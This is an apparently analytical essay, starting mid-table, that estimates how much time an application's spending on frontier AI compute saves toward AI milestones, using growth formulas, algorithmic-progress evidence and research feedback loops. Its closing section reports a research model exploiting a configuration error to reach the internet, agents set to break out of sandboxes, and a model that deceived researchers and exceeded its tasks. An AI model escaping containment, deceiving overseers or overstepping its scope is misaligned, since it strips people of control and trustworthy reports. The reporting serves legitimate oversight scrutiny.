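|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $31 billion | $20 billion | $19–22 billion | Accounts to September 2026, plus a projected fourth quarter |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | $25 billion | $20–33 billion | Brockman's testimony, which Epoch AI reported in May 2026 |
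| Google DeepMind | $45 billion | $23 billion | $11–34 billion | Epoch AI's chip counts for the end of 2025 |
| Meta | $22 billion | $11 billion | $5–17 billion | The same |
| SpaceXAI | $9 billion | $5 billion | $2–9 billion | The same, minus chips rented to Anthropic |
| All five | about $160 billion | about $80 billion | $60–110 billion | Sum of the rows |

The range for all five is a little narrower than the sum of the individual ranges, because the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. More than half of the total comes from figures from late 2025 or earlier plans, and the three rows based on chip counts could easily be off by half.

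In the first worked example, replacing the invented $30 billion with $80 billion cuts the time saved from 1.26 hours to 28 minutes (range 21 to 38 minutes). For Anthropic alone, the same $6 million of extra research compute is 0.03% of $20 billion and puts the company 1.9 hours ahead.

The guess that half of the compute goes to research doesn't affect these results if developers use new chips in the same proportions as old ones. The formula multiplies the new compute by the research share and then divides by total research compute, so the share cancels out. In the example, dividing $12 million of new compute by $160 billion for all uses gives 0.0075%, the same as dividing $6 million by $80 billion for research alone.

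The research share matters when the developer receiving the money has a different share from the group's. Anthropic uses two-thirds of its compute for research, so $12 million of new compute there adds $8 million to research, and the time saved rises to 38 minutes. The research share and the denominator also have to count the same work. If only one includes the developer's internal use of its own models, the result will be wrong in proportion to that use.

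The total also depends on which developers are counted. Microsoft and Amazon could add to it, but Epoch AI says it knows little about how much compute they use for their own frontier models. MiniMax and Z.ai would add little, since their combined research compute came to less than $400 million a year. If only Anthropic and OpenAI determine the pace of progress, the divisor is $45 billion, which gives about 51 minutes. The new share would also be higher in that case, because chips taken from Google or Meta would count as new.

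### Which year to divide by

The denominator should cover the period when the developer uses the compute that the money bought. Most of that compute arrives a year or more after the payment, and frontier developers will be spending much more by then.

Anthropic's contracts alone would more than triple its compute bill, before any new short-term capacity. The company spent roughly $21 billion on compute in the year to September 2026, if the press figures for 2025 are about right. In the year to September 2027 it has to pay roughly $70 billion under the contracts, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to CNN Chile. The five largest contracts by stated value would cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver everything, according to Tom's Hardware.

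If the whole frontier's research compute triples to $240 billion by the time the chips arrive, the $6 million in the example saves about 9 minutes instead of 28. If it only doubles, the money saves 14 minutes.

Dividing by an old figure causes the opposite error. People still quote OpenAI's $5 billion figure for 2024 because it is the best documented, but it is a fifth of the 2026 estimate. Dividing an application's 2026 payments by it would make their effect on OpenAI look five times as large as it is.

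The denominator doubles in under eight months if it grows threefold a year, and in six months if it grows fourfold. Even forecasts made in the same year can be too low. In April, *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion in 2026. The table's figures for the two companies add up to $81 billion, about a quarter more.

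Growth could slow, which would keep an estimate usable for longer. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, a post on LessWrong, describes projections of OpenAI's finances from 2025 to 2030 in which spending grows much more slowly than it has so far. If the denominator doubles each year, using a year-old figure makes the time saved look twice as long as it is, instead of three or four times.

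## Converting extra compute into time saved

In the latest version of the worked example, an application added $6 million to frontier research compute of $80 billion, an increase of 0.0075%. Dividing by a growth rate of 1.39 a year gave a saving of 28 minutes. This estimate is right if the application keeps adding 0.0075% every year as the frontier grows. If the application pays for one year and then closes, the saving starts below 28 minutes and shrinks. In both cases, the time saved also depends on whether researchers would have found the same algorithms without the extra compute.

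### An increase that lasts

Suppose frontier research compute starts at R₀ and grows at a steady rate g, so that after t years it stands at R₀e^(gt). An application's payments raise it by a fraction d and keep it that much higher, so at every date developers have 1 + d times the compute they would have had. Let s be the number of years by which this puts them ahead. At date t − s they already have what they would otherwise have had at date t:

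> (1 + d) × R₀e^(g(t − s)) = R₀e^(gt)

Dividing both sides by R₀e^(g(t − s)) leaves 1 + d = e^(gs), and taking natural logarithms gives:

> s = ln(1 + d) ÷ g, which is very close to d ÷ g when d is small

For example, if payments keep research compute 1% higher and compute grows fourfold a year, developers reach every level of compute 0.01 ÷ ln(4) = 0.0072 years earlier, or 2.6 days. No single application comes near 1%, but the time saved is proportional to the increase, so an extra 0.01% saves 38 minutes.

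In this formula, the time saved depends on how fast compute would have grown anyway. An extra 1% saves 3.3 days if compute grows threefold a year and 5.3 days if it grows twofold, because developers would have taken longer to add the 1% themselves at the slower rate. The time saved doesn't depend on how much better a model gets with more compute. If returns diminish, developers need a larger increase in compute to reach the next level of ability, but they still have each amount of compute s years sooner.

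### A single sum

If the application pays once and then shuts down, the money funds some experiments that AI developers would not otherwise have run. They keep what they learned, but they have no extra compute the following year.

Assume that a milestone arrives once developers have put a certain total amount of compute into research, counting everything up to that date. The single sum X supplies part of that total, so developers have X less to supply themselves. Around the milestone's date they are using research compute at a rate of R a year, so the last X would have taken them X ÷ R years:

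> Time saved = X ÷ R

If X is $8 million and R is $80 billion a year, the saving is 0.0001 years, or 53 minutes. If the milestone is a year further off and research compute has quadrupled by then, the same $8 million saves 13 minutes. If it is two years further off and research compute has quadrupled again, the saving is about three minutes. Developers still have the results of the extra experiments, but each year they can do that much research in a quarter of the time. At the same growth rate, a day saved today shrinks to six hours after a year and an hour and a half after two.

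X and R must use the same compute prices. If spending triples while chips improve enough for compute to quadruple, $8 million of 2026 compute would cost $6 million in 2027. Dividing $6 million by $240 billion gives 13 minutes again, whereas dividing $8 million gives 18.

The formula does not include the date of the payment. A given amount of compute has the same effect on a 2028 milestone whether it is bought in 2026 or 2027, provided that developers have used it by then. This is a simplification, since an early result can make later experiments more productive. If instead only the current training run counted, the benefit of a single payment would disappear once the next run began. It is more plausible that the benefits accumulate, because developers spend most of their research compute on experiments.

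The two formulas are consistent because a lasting increase is a series of single sums, with new payments making up for the shrinking effect of old ones. If research compute grows fourfold a year, developers used three-quarters of their total to date in the most recent year. An increase that began a year ago has therefore produced three-quarters of the full time saving, d ÷ g, and one that began two years ago has produced 94%.

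The table applies this to the $6 million example. Research compute totals $80 billion over the year and grows fourfold, reaching a rate of $148 billion a year by December. At that rate, the first year's money has saved 21 minutes by then. All amounts are in first-year prices.

| Time saved on a milestone at the end of | $6 million in year 1 only | $6 million every year | 0.0075% of research compute every year |
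|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 21 minutes | 21 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Year 2 | 5 minutes | 11 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Year 3 | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 28 minutes |

Only the customer whose bill quadruples every year reaches the full 28 minutes.

### When algorithms improve too

Researchers also find algorithms that reach the same ability with less compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year while compute quadruples, effective compute grows twelvefold, and its continuous growth rate is 1.39 + 1.10, or about 2.48 a year.

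If researchers would find those algorithms on the same dates with or without the application, an extra 1% of compute adds 1% to effective compute, which developers would have gained in 1.5 days anyway. This saves 44% less time than the 2.6 days from compute alone. The time saved by a one-time sum is also 44% lower.

But researchers find algorithms by running experiments, and extra compute pays for more of them. Let r be the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research compute stays 1% higher, and let a be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Then:

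> Time saved = d × (1 + r) ÷ (g + a)

If algorithms improve regardless of compute, r is zero and the formula gives 1.5 days for 1%. If compute alone drives algorithmic progress, compute growing at rate g makes efficiency grow at r × g, so a equals r × g. The denominator becomes g × (1 + r), the (1 + r) cancels, and the time saved is d ÷ g again. Algorithmic progress no longer reduces the time saved, because the extra compute speeds up algorithms in the same proportion as it adds to compute.

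Estimates of a vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists a threefold yearly gain for pre-training, and gains of 3.5-fold and tenfold for all stages of training. If algorithms improved tenfold a year without help from extra compute, 1% more compute would save only one day.

The same paper offers a way to estimate r. A company that spends efficiently divides its research budget so that an extra dollar brings the same result whether it goes to chips or staff. In that case, 1% more compute raises research effort by 1% times compute's share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models, which leaves roughly two-thirds for compute. They also estimate that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, because effort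 and efficiency have each tripled yearly. Multiplying the two gives an r of 0.67.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate for OpenAI that reverses the weights, with labour accounting for about two-thirds of research effort and compute for a third. In that estimate, 1% more effort improves algorithms by 0.95%, which gives an r of about 0.31.

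| Assumption about algorithms | r | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time saved by 1% more compute | Time saved in the $6 million example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They improve regardless of compute | 0 | Tenfold | 1.0 day | 11 minutes |
| They improve regardless of compute | 0 | Threefold | 1.5 days | 16 minutes |
| Compute is a third of research effort | 0.31 | Threefold | 1.9 days | 21 minutes |
| Compute is two-thirds of research effort | 0.67 | Threefold | 2.4 days | 26 minutes |
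| Compute drives all the improvement | 0.79 | Threefold | 2.6 days | 28 minutes |

The last column assumes a bill that keeps pace with the frontier.

### Evidence on whether algorithms need compute

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. At high values, more of one can make up for less of the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity between researchers and compute at AI companies in two ways, with opposite results. When compute is measured as total research compute, the elasticity is 2.58, so researchers can largely make up for missing compute. When it is measured as the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, the elasticity is −0.10, or effectively zero.

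The answers differ because the price of compute has fallen while the price of a frontier-sized experiment has risen faster than wages. If developers need frontier-sized experiments to test ideas, extra compute helps a great deal. If they can learn the same things from small models, they could keep making progress with more staff and fewer chips. The data do not show which is true, and Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

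In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested which improvements made language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain at that size, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the total gain.

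Then they trained the models at several sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about an eighth of the compute of the older LSTM design to reach a modest accuracy and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one, so its advantage grew with scale. They extrapolated this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and added the gain from dividing the budget better between model size and training data, which also grows with scale. The total gain was 3,360-fold, and these two changes accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

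Developers who already had the Transformer got much of that gain just by training larger models. If 88% of today's algorithmic progress also follows from growing compute, 1% more compute saves about 2.5 days, close to the full d ÷ g. Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline model. A series of ever larger Transformers with one later improvement seems to gain 63% in efficiency each year compared with an LSTM, but compared with a plain Transformer it gains nothing after the initial twofold improvement.

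However, the largest models in those experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size, so the 88% depends on a long extrapolation. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does not settle the question for newer models. Its main method assumes that a better algorithm brings the same gain at every training budget, and an appendix considers gains that grow with the budget but does not measure them.

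Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. With less compute, they might have found algorithms suited to smaller budgets. This is a serious objection to predicting what would happen if compute stopped growing, but it matters much less when estimating the effect of 0.01% more chips, because researchers wouldn't change their programme over such a small increase.

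There is also evidence that ideas can be scarcer than compute. A leading contributor to a public contest to speed up the training of a small model told METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," though experiments on that contest's tiny model cost very little. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model, attributes most future progress to software in the majority of its simulations, but it predicts that limited compute for experiments will hold software back even when AI systems do the coding.

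Compute seems to drive much of algorithmic progress, so it is reasonable to multiply d ÷ g by about 0.8, with a range of 0.55 to 1. This lowers the estimate from 28 minutes to about 23, with a range of 16 to 28. If the tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress is right, the time saved would be lower.

### How much delay slower compute growth would cause

Whitfill and colleagues asked in November 2025 how much later AI would reach a given ability if compute grew more slowly. They measured ability by the time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

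Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends on effective training compute. In the second, a standard economic model of research, algorithms improve faster when developers run more experiments and may become harder to improve as the easy ideas run out. In the main version, experimental compute is the only input to research. Once growth rates settle, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to that of experimental compute, so the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of total research compute. If compute growth halves, the horizon's growth halves.

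The historical data on OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 are a reconstruction based on its tax filings as a non-profit and Epoch AI's estimates. Converting dollars into arithmetic operations required guessing which chips OpenAI used and how efficiently it used them. Research compute and the time horizon both grew at steady and nearly equal rates.

Whitfill and colleagues also tested whether the horizon depends on compute in the way the model requires. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families each contain models of different sizes with essentially the same algorithms, so differences within a family should come mostly from compute. Across 30 measurements, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and data. Each 1% of extra training compute lengthened the horizon by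 about 0.45% with algorithms held fixed. The gains seemed to level off for the largest models, and they do not regard the test as decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending to 2030, which keeps pace with the historical trend until about 2028 and then falls behind. For later years, the forecast assumes that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a separate reason to expect a slowdown: each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it.

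| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress toward them happens after growth has slowed. Diminishing returns lengthen the delays further, since each step then needs a larger increase in compute.

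We can check d ÷ g with the same model. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate. At that pace, compute grows roughly a hundredfold in four years. In 2033, a company still on the old trend would have about a hundred times the compute of the slowed company and would have reached one-month tasks four years earlier.

The model treats equal percentage increases in compute alike, and multiplying compute by a hundred takes about 463 increases of 1%. Four years divided by 463 is 3.2 days for each 1%. At 3.3-fold growth, d ÷ g gives 3.1 days, and the difference comes from rounding the dates. The close match between the two results confirms only the arithmetic, because the model assumes that compute drives all algorithmic progress, the same assumption that makes the cut for algorithms disappear.

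Whitfill and colleagues relaxed that assumption by adding researchers to the model. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute reduced the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The forecast also leaves out the possibility that AI systems improve software quickly without more compute, and the delay between getting compute and releasing a model. If research compute and training compute grew at different rates, the proportional link would hold only approximately.

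The weakest assumption is now that the time horizon grows at a constant rate. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that this growth had sped up when reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, arrived. If it sped up without a matching rise in compute growth, then something else also drives the horizon, and a slowdown in compute would cause a shorter delay than the table suggests.

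### The price of a 1% gain on a small benchmark

Developers can also spend money directly on better algorithms. In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and AI agents make equal progress. Agents tend to do better than people with small budgets and worse with large ones.

To measure it, METR needed the price of human progress on a real problem. It chose the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

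METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements. They had spent about 24 hours on each, and the six together saved 9.8% of the training time, which comes to about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also asked an AI model to estimate the work behind every entry from the code and discussions. The model's estimates for the six improvements were about a third too low, so METR scaled up all of its estimates, which gave roughly 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The cost of a 1% saving stayed roughly steady while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half.

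Six AI models then worked on the problem alone, with budgets of up to $10,000 for chips and model use. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, and it made the training about 1.5% faster. Its horizon assumes that 1% of human progress costs $2,500, and would be $120 if that cost were $1,000 or $14,400 if it were $10,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of the model's speed gain, because some of its changes worked only for this target.

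At the contest price of $2,500, a 1% efficiency gain looks like a very cheap way to save time. Applied to all frontier research, it would save 1.5 days if effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Adding 1% to frontier research compute costs about $800 million. Taken literally, these figures would make labour more than 300,000 times as effective per dollar as chips, and developers would be hiring people instead of building data centres.

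The price does not apply to frontier developers, because contributors can test an idea on this model in minutes. Testing whether an idea works on a large model may take a frontier developer millions of dollars of compute. METR's estimate leaves out spending on chips, which was only $3,000 to $4,000 across all entries for each of the two contributors interviewed. It also leaves out most of the earlier research that contributors borrowed from. Original improvements took about eight times as much work for each 1% as those copied from elsewhere.

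An improvement found on a small model may also help a large one less. The maintainer described most of the agents' changes as adjusting settings, which would be less useful for other models. Some improvements do carry over. For example, AI developers have widely adopted Muon, a training method invented for the contest. But nobody knows what fraction of the contest's gains carries over.

Even a reliable price for frontier algorithms would not show how much time API spending saves, because the chain follows money that developers spend on compute. If a developer spent some of its extra revenue on hiring researchers instead, such a price could be used to convert that part into time. A developer could calculate its own price by dividing its spending on staff and experiments by the percentage gains they produce.

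### What capability trends show about one extra percent

Published scores offer another way to estimate the effect of 1% more compute, because they show how ability has risen with compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Cunningham and colleagues find that it rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, so 1% more compute adds about 0.065 points. That is a fifteenth of the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

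To convert that into time, we need to know how quickly the index rises. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. METR had tested Opus 4.8 by July 2026, so the increase took at most 17 months, and the index rose by at least 11 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 0.065 points takes 2.1 days or less. This estimate is within the range from the formulas, but it counts only the direct effect of compute, not any algorithms that the extra experiments would have found.

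The 6.5-point estimate may also be too high or too low. Newer models are usually trained with more compute, better algorithms and better data, so comparing models can overstate the gains from compute. Developers have published little about training compute since 2024, so the estimate relies mostly on older models.

A trend over time has the same problem more severely, because everything that improves AI changes together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. The capabilities index, the time horizon and a combined mathematics score had accelerated. The best fit for these three was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, with the second starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which gives models few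 attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

Epoch AI could not isolate a single cause of the acceleration. Around the same time, developers began to use more compute when running models, did more reinforcement learning and trained models to reason in text. The three measures that accelerated also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and training is easiest.

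The time saved by extra compute depends heavily on why effective compute is growing faster. Suppose it now grows at a rate of 4.97 a year, twice the earlier figure. If the extra speed came from ideas that researchers would have had anyway, 1% more compute saves only 0.7 days. If it came from using more compute in new ways, such as reinforcement learning, 1% more could still save close to 2.6 days. The trend line looks the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

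The measurements also cannot detect an effect as small as 1%. METR (2026) notes that a different way of averaging the times people took on its tasks would raise those averages by about 25%. With the slope that Whitfill and colleagues found, a developer would need about 63% more training compute to lengthen a model's horizon by that much. METR also warns that a 50% horizon of a given number of hours does not mean that people can hand all shorter tasks to AI, so this measure does not show how many hours AI saves on real work.

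A controlled experiment could measure r more directly than any trend. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a developer give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff time and compute and compare their progress, though they acknowledge that this would be expensive. The cheapest option they suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the compute, with twice the researchers, and with both doubled.

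## Whether time saved now is still saved years later

After the allowance for algorithms, the $6 million example saved about 23 minutes. This estimate assumes that spending moves the whole curve of AI progress slightly earlier without changing its shape. If the application's bill keeps pace with the frontier, next year's model and a milestone in 2031 both arrive 23 minutes sooner. But developers might have caught up by 2031 without the application's money. The early gain might also lead to further gains, or a safety test might delay the milestone no matter how much compute developers have.

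### Whether developers would have caught up

The best-known dispute about catching up concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to early 2021, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. Critics said his work had made AI more profitable and so sped up dangerous progress. He published a defence in 2023.

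He argued that RLHF had so far mattered little to developers' income, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. In his view, others would have developed RLHF anyway by the time it was worth a lot of money.

Christiano also argued that holding AI back leads to faster progress later, an effect known as an overhang. If products make poor use of their models, people underestimate AI and spend less on it. When someone shows what the models can do, spending jumps, and developers scale up faster from a lower starting point. He expected this to cancel most of the delay that avoiding RLHF would have caused.

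His "wild guess" was that he had sped AI up by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020 and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A 0.3% speedup over four years gains 4.4 days, so "a few days" is roughly the lead before any catching up. The guesses are too rough to tell whether he had already allowed for catching up.

One commenter replied that ChatGPT alone had been worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. The commenter credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano answered that ChatGPT attracted so much attention because people hadn't realised how good the models had become, and that they would probably have found out when GPT-4 was released. He thought it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

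New money saves much more time than money that only arrives early. At fourfold annual growth, a lasting 5% increase in research compute saves about 13 days. If the increase lasts only six months, because the same money would have arrived by then anyway, the time saved peaks at about 6.5 days and falls to 1.6 days a year later.

The commenter guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so ChatGPT's $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Investment might vary by half from year to year, and successful products might explain half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would account for 8% to 20% of the effect of all products. The commenter found this plausible for the biggest AI product in years.

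Christiano accepted the 2% to 5% under this broad definition of investment. He estimated that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. The formula for a lasting increase gives 5 to 13 days, close to his estimate.

The commenter's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. It counted each dollar of the $10 billion as worth three to five dollars of average AI spending, because more of the money would go directly towards AGI. That raises the increase to 6–25%, for which the formula gives two to eight weeks. The rest of the estimate must come from the possibility that ChatGPT changed the race between companies in ways that a dollar amount doesn't measure.

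Another commenter thought the total was far too high, arguing that if four large technology companies each invested $50 billion, each would have to pay for about 55,000 more people and their equipment. The commenter guessed $50 billion for the major companies combined. Against that total, $10 billion is a 20% increase and saves nearly seven weeks. So the two sides could agree about catching up and still differ by weeks in their estimates of the time saved, depending on which investment they count.

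### Conjecture's objection

In February 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture replied to Christiano in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argued that few researchers worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT, so nobody should assume that others would soon have made the same discoveries. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning. A small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon knew the trick a few years before it spread. Once it was widely known, developers trained models to do it, and the models' abilities improved significantly.

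The example shows that developers can overlook a valuable idea for years, but not whether they made up the lost time once they learned of it, as Christiano's overhang argument predicts they would.

Conjecture also drew AI progress as an exponential curve and argued that a small push early on has large effects later. On such a curve, the push has a growing effect on ability, but the time saved stays the same. If a developer has 101 units of compute instead of 100, and compute quadruples each year, the gap grows from 1 unit to 4 and then 16, but the lead stays at 2.6 days. Conjecture's conclusion that a slight push brings catastrophe "significantly earlier" needs another premise, such as that AI progress speeds up further progress.

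Its other objection, that many small accelerations add up, is correct. If 100 applications each save 23 minutes, together they save 38 hours. This doesn't change the estimate for any one application, but it is a reason not to tell every company that its share is too small to matter.

Christiano's side therefore has to assume that other people would soon have supplied the idea or the money, and that growth would then have been faster because the earlier push was missing. Conjecture has to assume that rivals would have been slow and that any later catch-up would be weak.

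Christiano's mechanism is much weaker for API spending in 2026. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in November, so they no longer need a product to show them that AI matters. The limited supply of chips is a better reason to expect catching up. Frontier developers now take much of their extra compute from other users, but on current trends two of them could hold about 80% of the world's supply by around 2031. By then they would have taken most of those chips from other users even without the application's spending, so the only compute it added for good would be chips that manufacturers would not otherwise have made.

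In the earlier central estimates, 70% of the extra compute is new to the frontier and 30% is new to the world. If only the compute that is new to the world lasts, an application that keeps paying still has about 40% of its original effect on a milestone in 2031, and its effect on next year's model is unchanged.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Besides the loop through revenue and compute, an early gain can lead to later ones through a research loop, in which better models help researchers find better algorithms, which lead to better models. In September 2026, a group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR worked out when such loops would make progress self-sustaining, which they define as continuing to speed up even without growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute.

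For the research loop, the condition comes down to multiplying three quantities:

> Loop strength = return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic efficiency

The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort, which is 1 if both triple each year. For the last quantity, Cunningham and colleagues reuse their 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that better algorithms raise ability as much as extra compute does.

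With those two values, loop strength reaches 1 when each extra index point makes research about 15% more productive. Below 1, the loop adds to growth, but growth fades unless other inputs keep growing. At exactly 1, growth is steady, and above 1 it accelerates even if other inputs stop growing.

The middle quantity, research gain per index point, is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's engineers reported in early 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, studies did not clearly show any productivity gain, and Claude had gained about 16 index points since then. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. The loop strength is then about 0.6, so by this estimate the loop doesn't yet sustain itself.

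Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would imply a loop strength of about 0.3. But each new model seems to affect research more than the last, so an average over the past year and a half may understate the next one's effect.

The result depends just as much on how fast algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the paper, while research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1. The threshold then falls from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may also be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July that the share of research compute used for coding by its own models was 100 times what it had been six months earlier. If effort also grew tenfold a year, the threshold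 would return to 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues cite other Anthropic measurements that also rose. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025.

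These figures are hard to convert into a loop strength because extra lines of code can be less useful than earlier ones, and Anthropic was measuring its own product. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a safety rating of "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026, in Russian), but that rating doesn't measure how much faster research goes.

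The loop could also weaken as AI improves. AI may speed up only some parts of model development, leaving the other parts to limit progress. Some improvements also have a maximum, since code that already runs at 50% of its maximum speed can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of growth, and think AI might become much better at optimising code and algorithms before it improves as much at broader work. An early gain could then matter more for a milestone in AI research than for one in the wider economy.

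### How a loop keeps an early gain alive

This example shows how a loop changes the effect of a one-time payment by an application. Suppose the payment leaves developers with 1% more completed research at the end of the year than they would otherwise have had. If total completed research quadruples over the next year, the earlier gain is only 0.25% of the new total.

Now suppose the loop has a strength of 0.6, so 1% more completed research makes the next year's work 0.6% more productive. That year's work is three-quarters of the new total, so the loop adds 0.45%. The developers' lead is 0.70% instead of 0.25%.

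In the earlier worked example, $6 million paid in a single year had saved 21 minutes by the end of that year. The table shows what is left of this lead with loops of different strengths:

| Loop strength | End of year 1 | End of year 2 | End of year 3 | End of year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 5 seconds |
| 0.3 | 21 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
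| 0.6 | 21 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1 | 21 minutes | 21 minutes | 21 minutes | 21 minutes |

A loop of strength 0.6 makes the saving at the end of year 3 about eight times as large as it would be without the loop, but the saving never exceeds the original 21 minutes. Even a loop stronger than 1 wouldn't necessarily push it above 21 minutes. The percentage lead would grow each year, but AI progress would also speed up, so closing the larger gap would take no longer. If progress depended only on its own output, developers who started 21 minutes ahead would reach each later stage 21 minutes earlier.

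If an API bill keeps pace with the frontier and growth is steady, the research loop doesn't raise the estimate above 28 minutes, because the loop speeds up overall progress as much as it raises the value of the extra compute.

The revenue loop can raise the estimate because it adds compute. Suppose 1% more compute leads to better models, higher sales and then another 0.2% of compute, an invented figure. That 0.2% leads to another 0.04%, and so on, until the total reaches 1.25%. The observed growth of compute already includes the loop's contribution, so the extra compute should include it too. In this example, the estimate rises from 23 minutes to 29.

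Nobody has published a good estimate of the revenue loop's strength. Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors, not customers, still pay for much of what AI companies spend, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of revenue from better models. They also show that the strengths of different loops add up, so if the research loop had a strength of 0.6, the economic loops would have to contribute only 0.4 for progress to sustain itself.

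### When compute does not set the date

Money that buys compute saves time only if the developer is waiting for compute. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work for other reasons.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October. METR and Redwood Research, which had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, said they had not verified the company's fixes, according to The Straits Times'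 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI also shelved a finished model in September. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the model tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). OpenAI said only that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done. It released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

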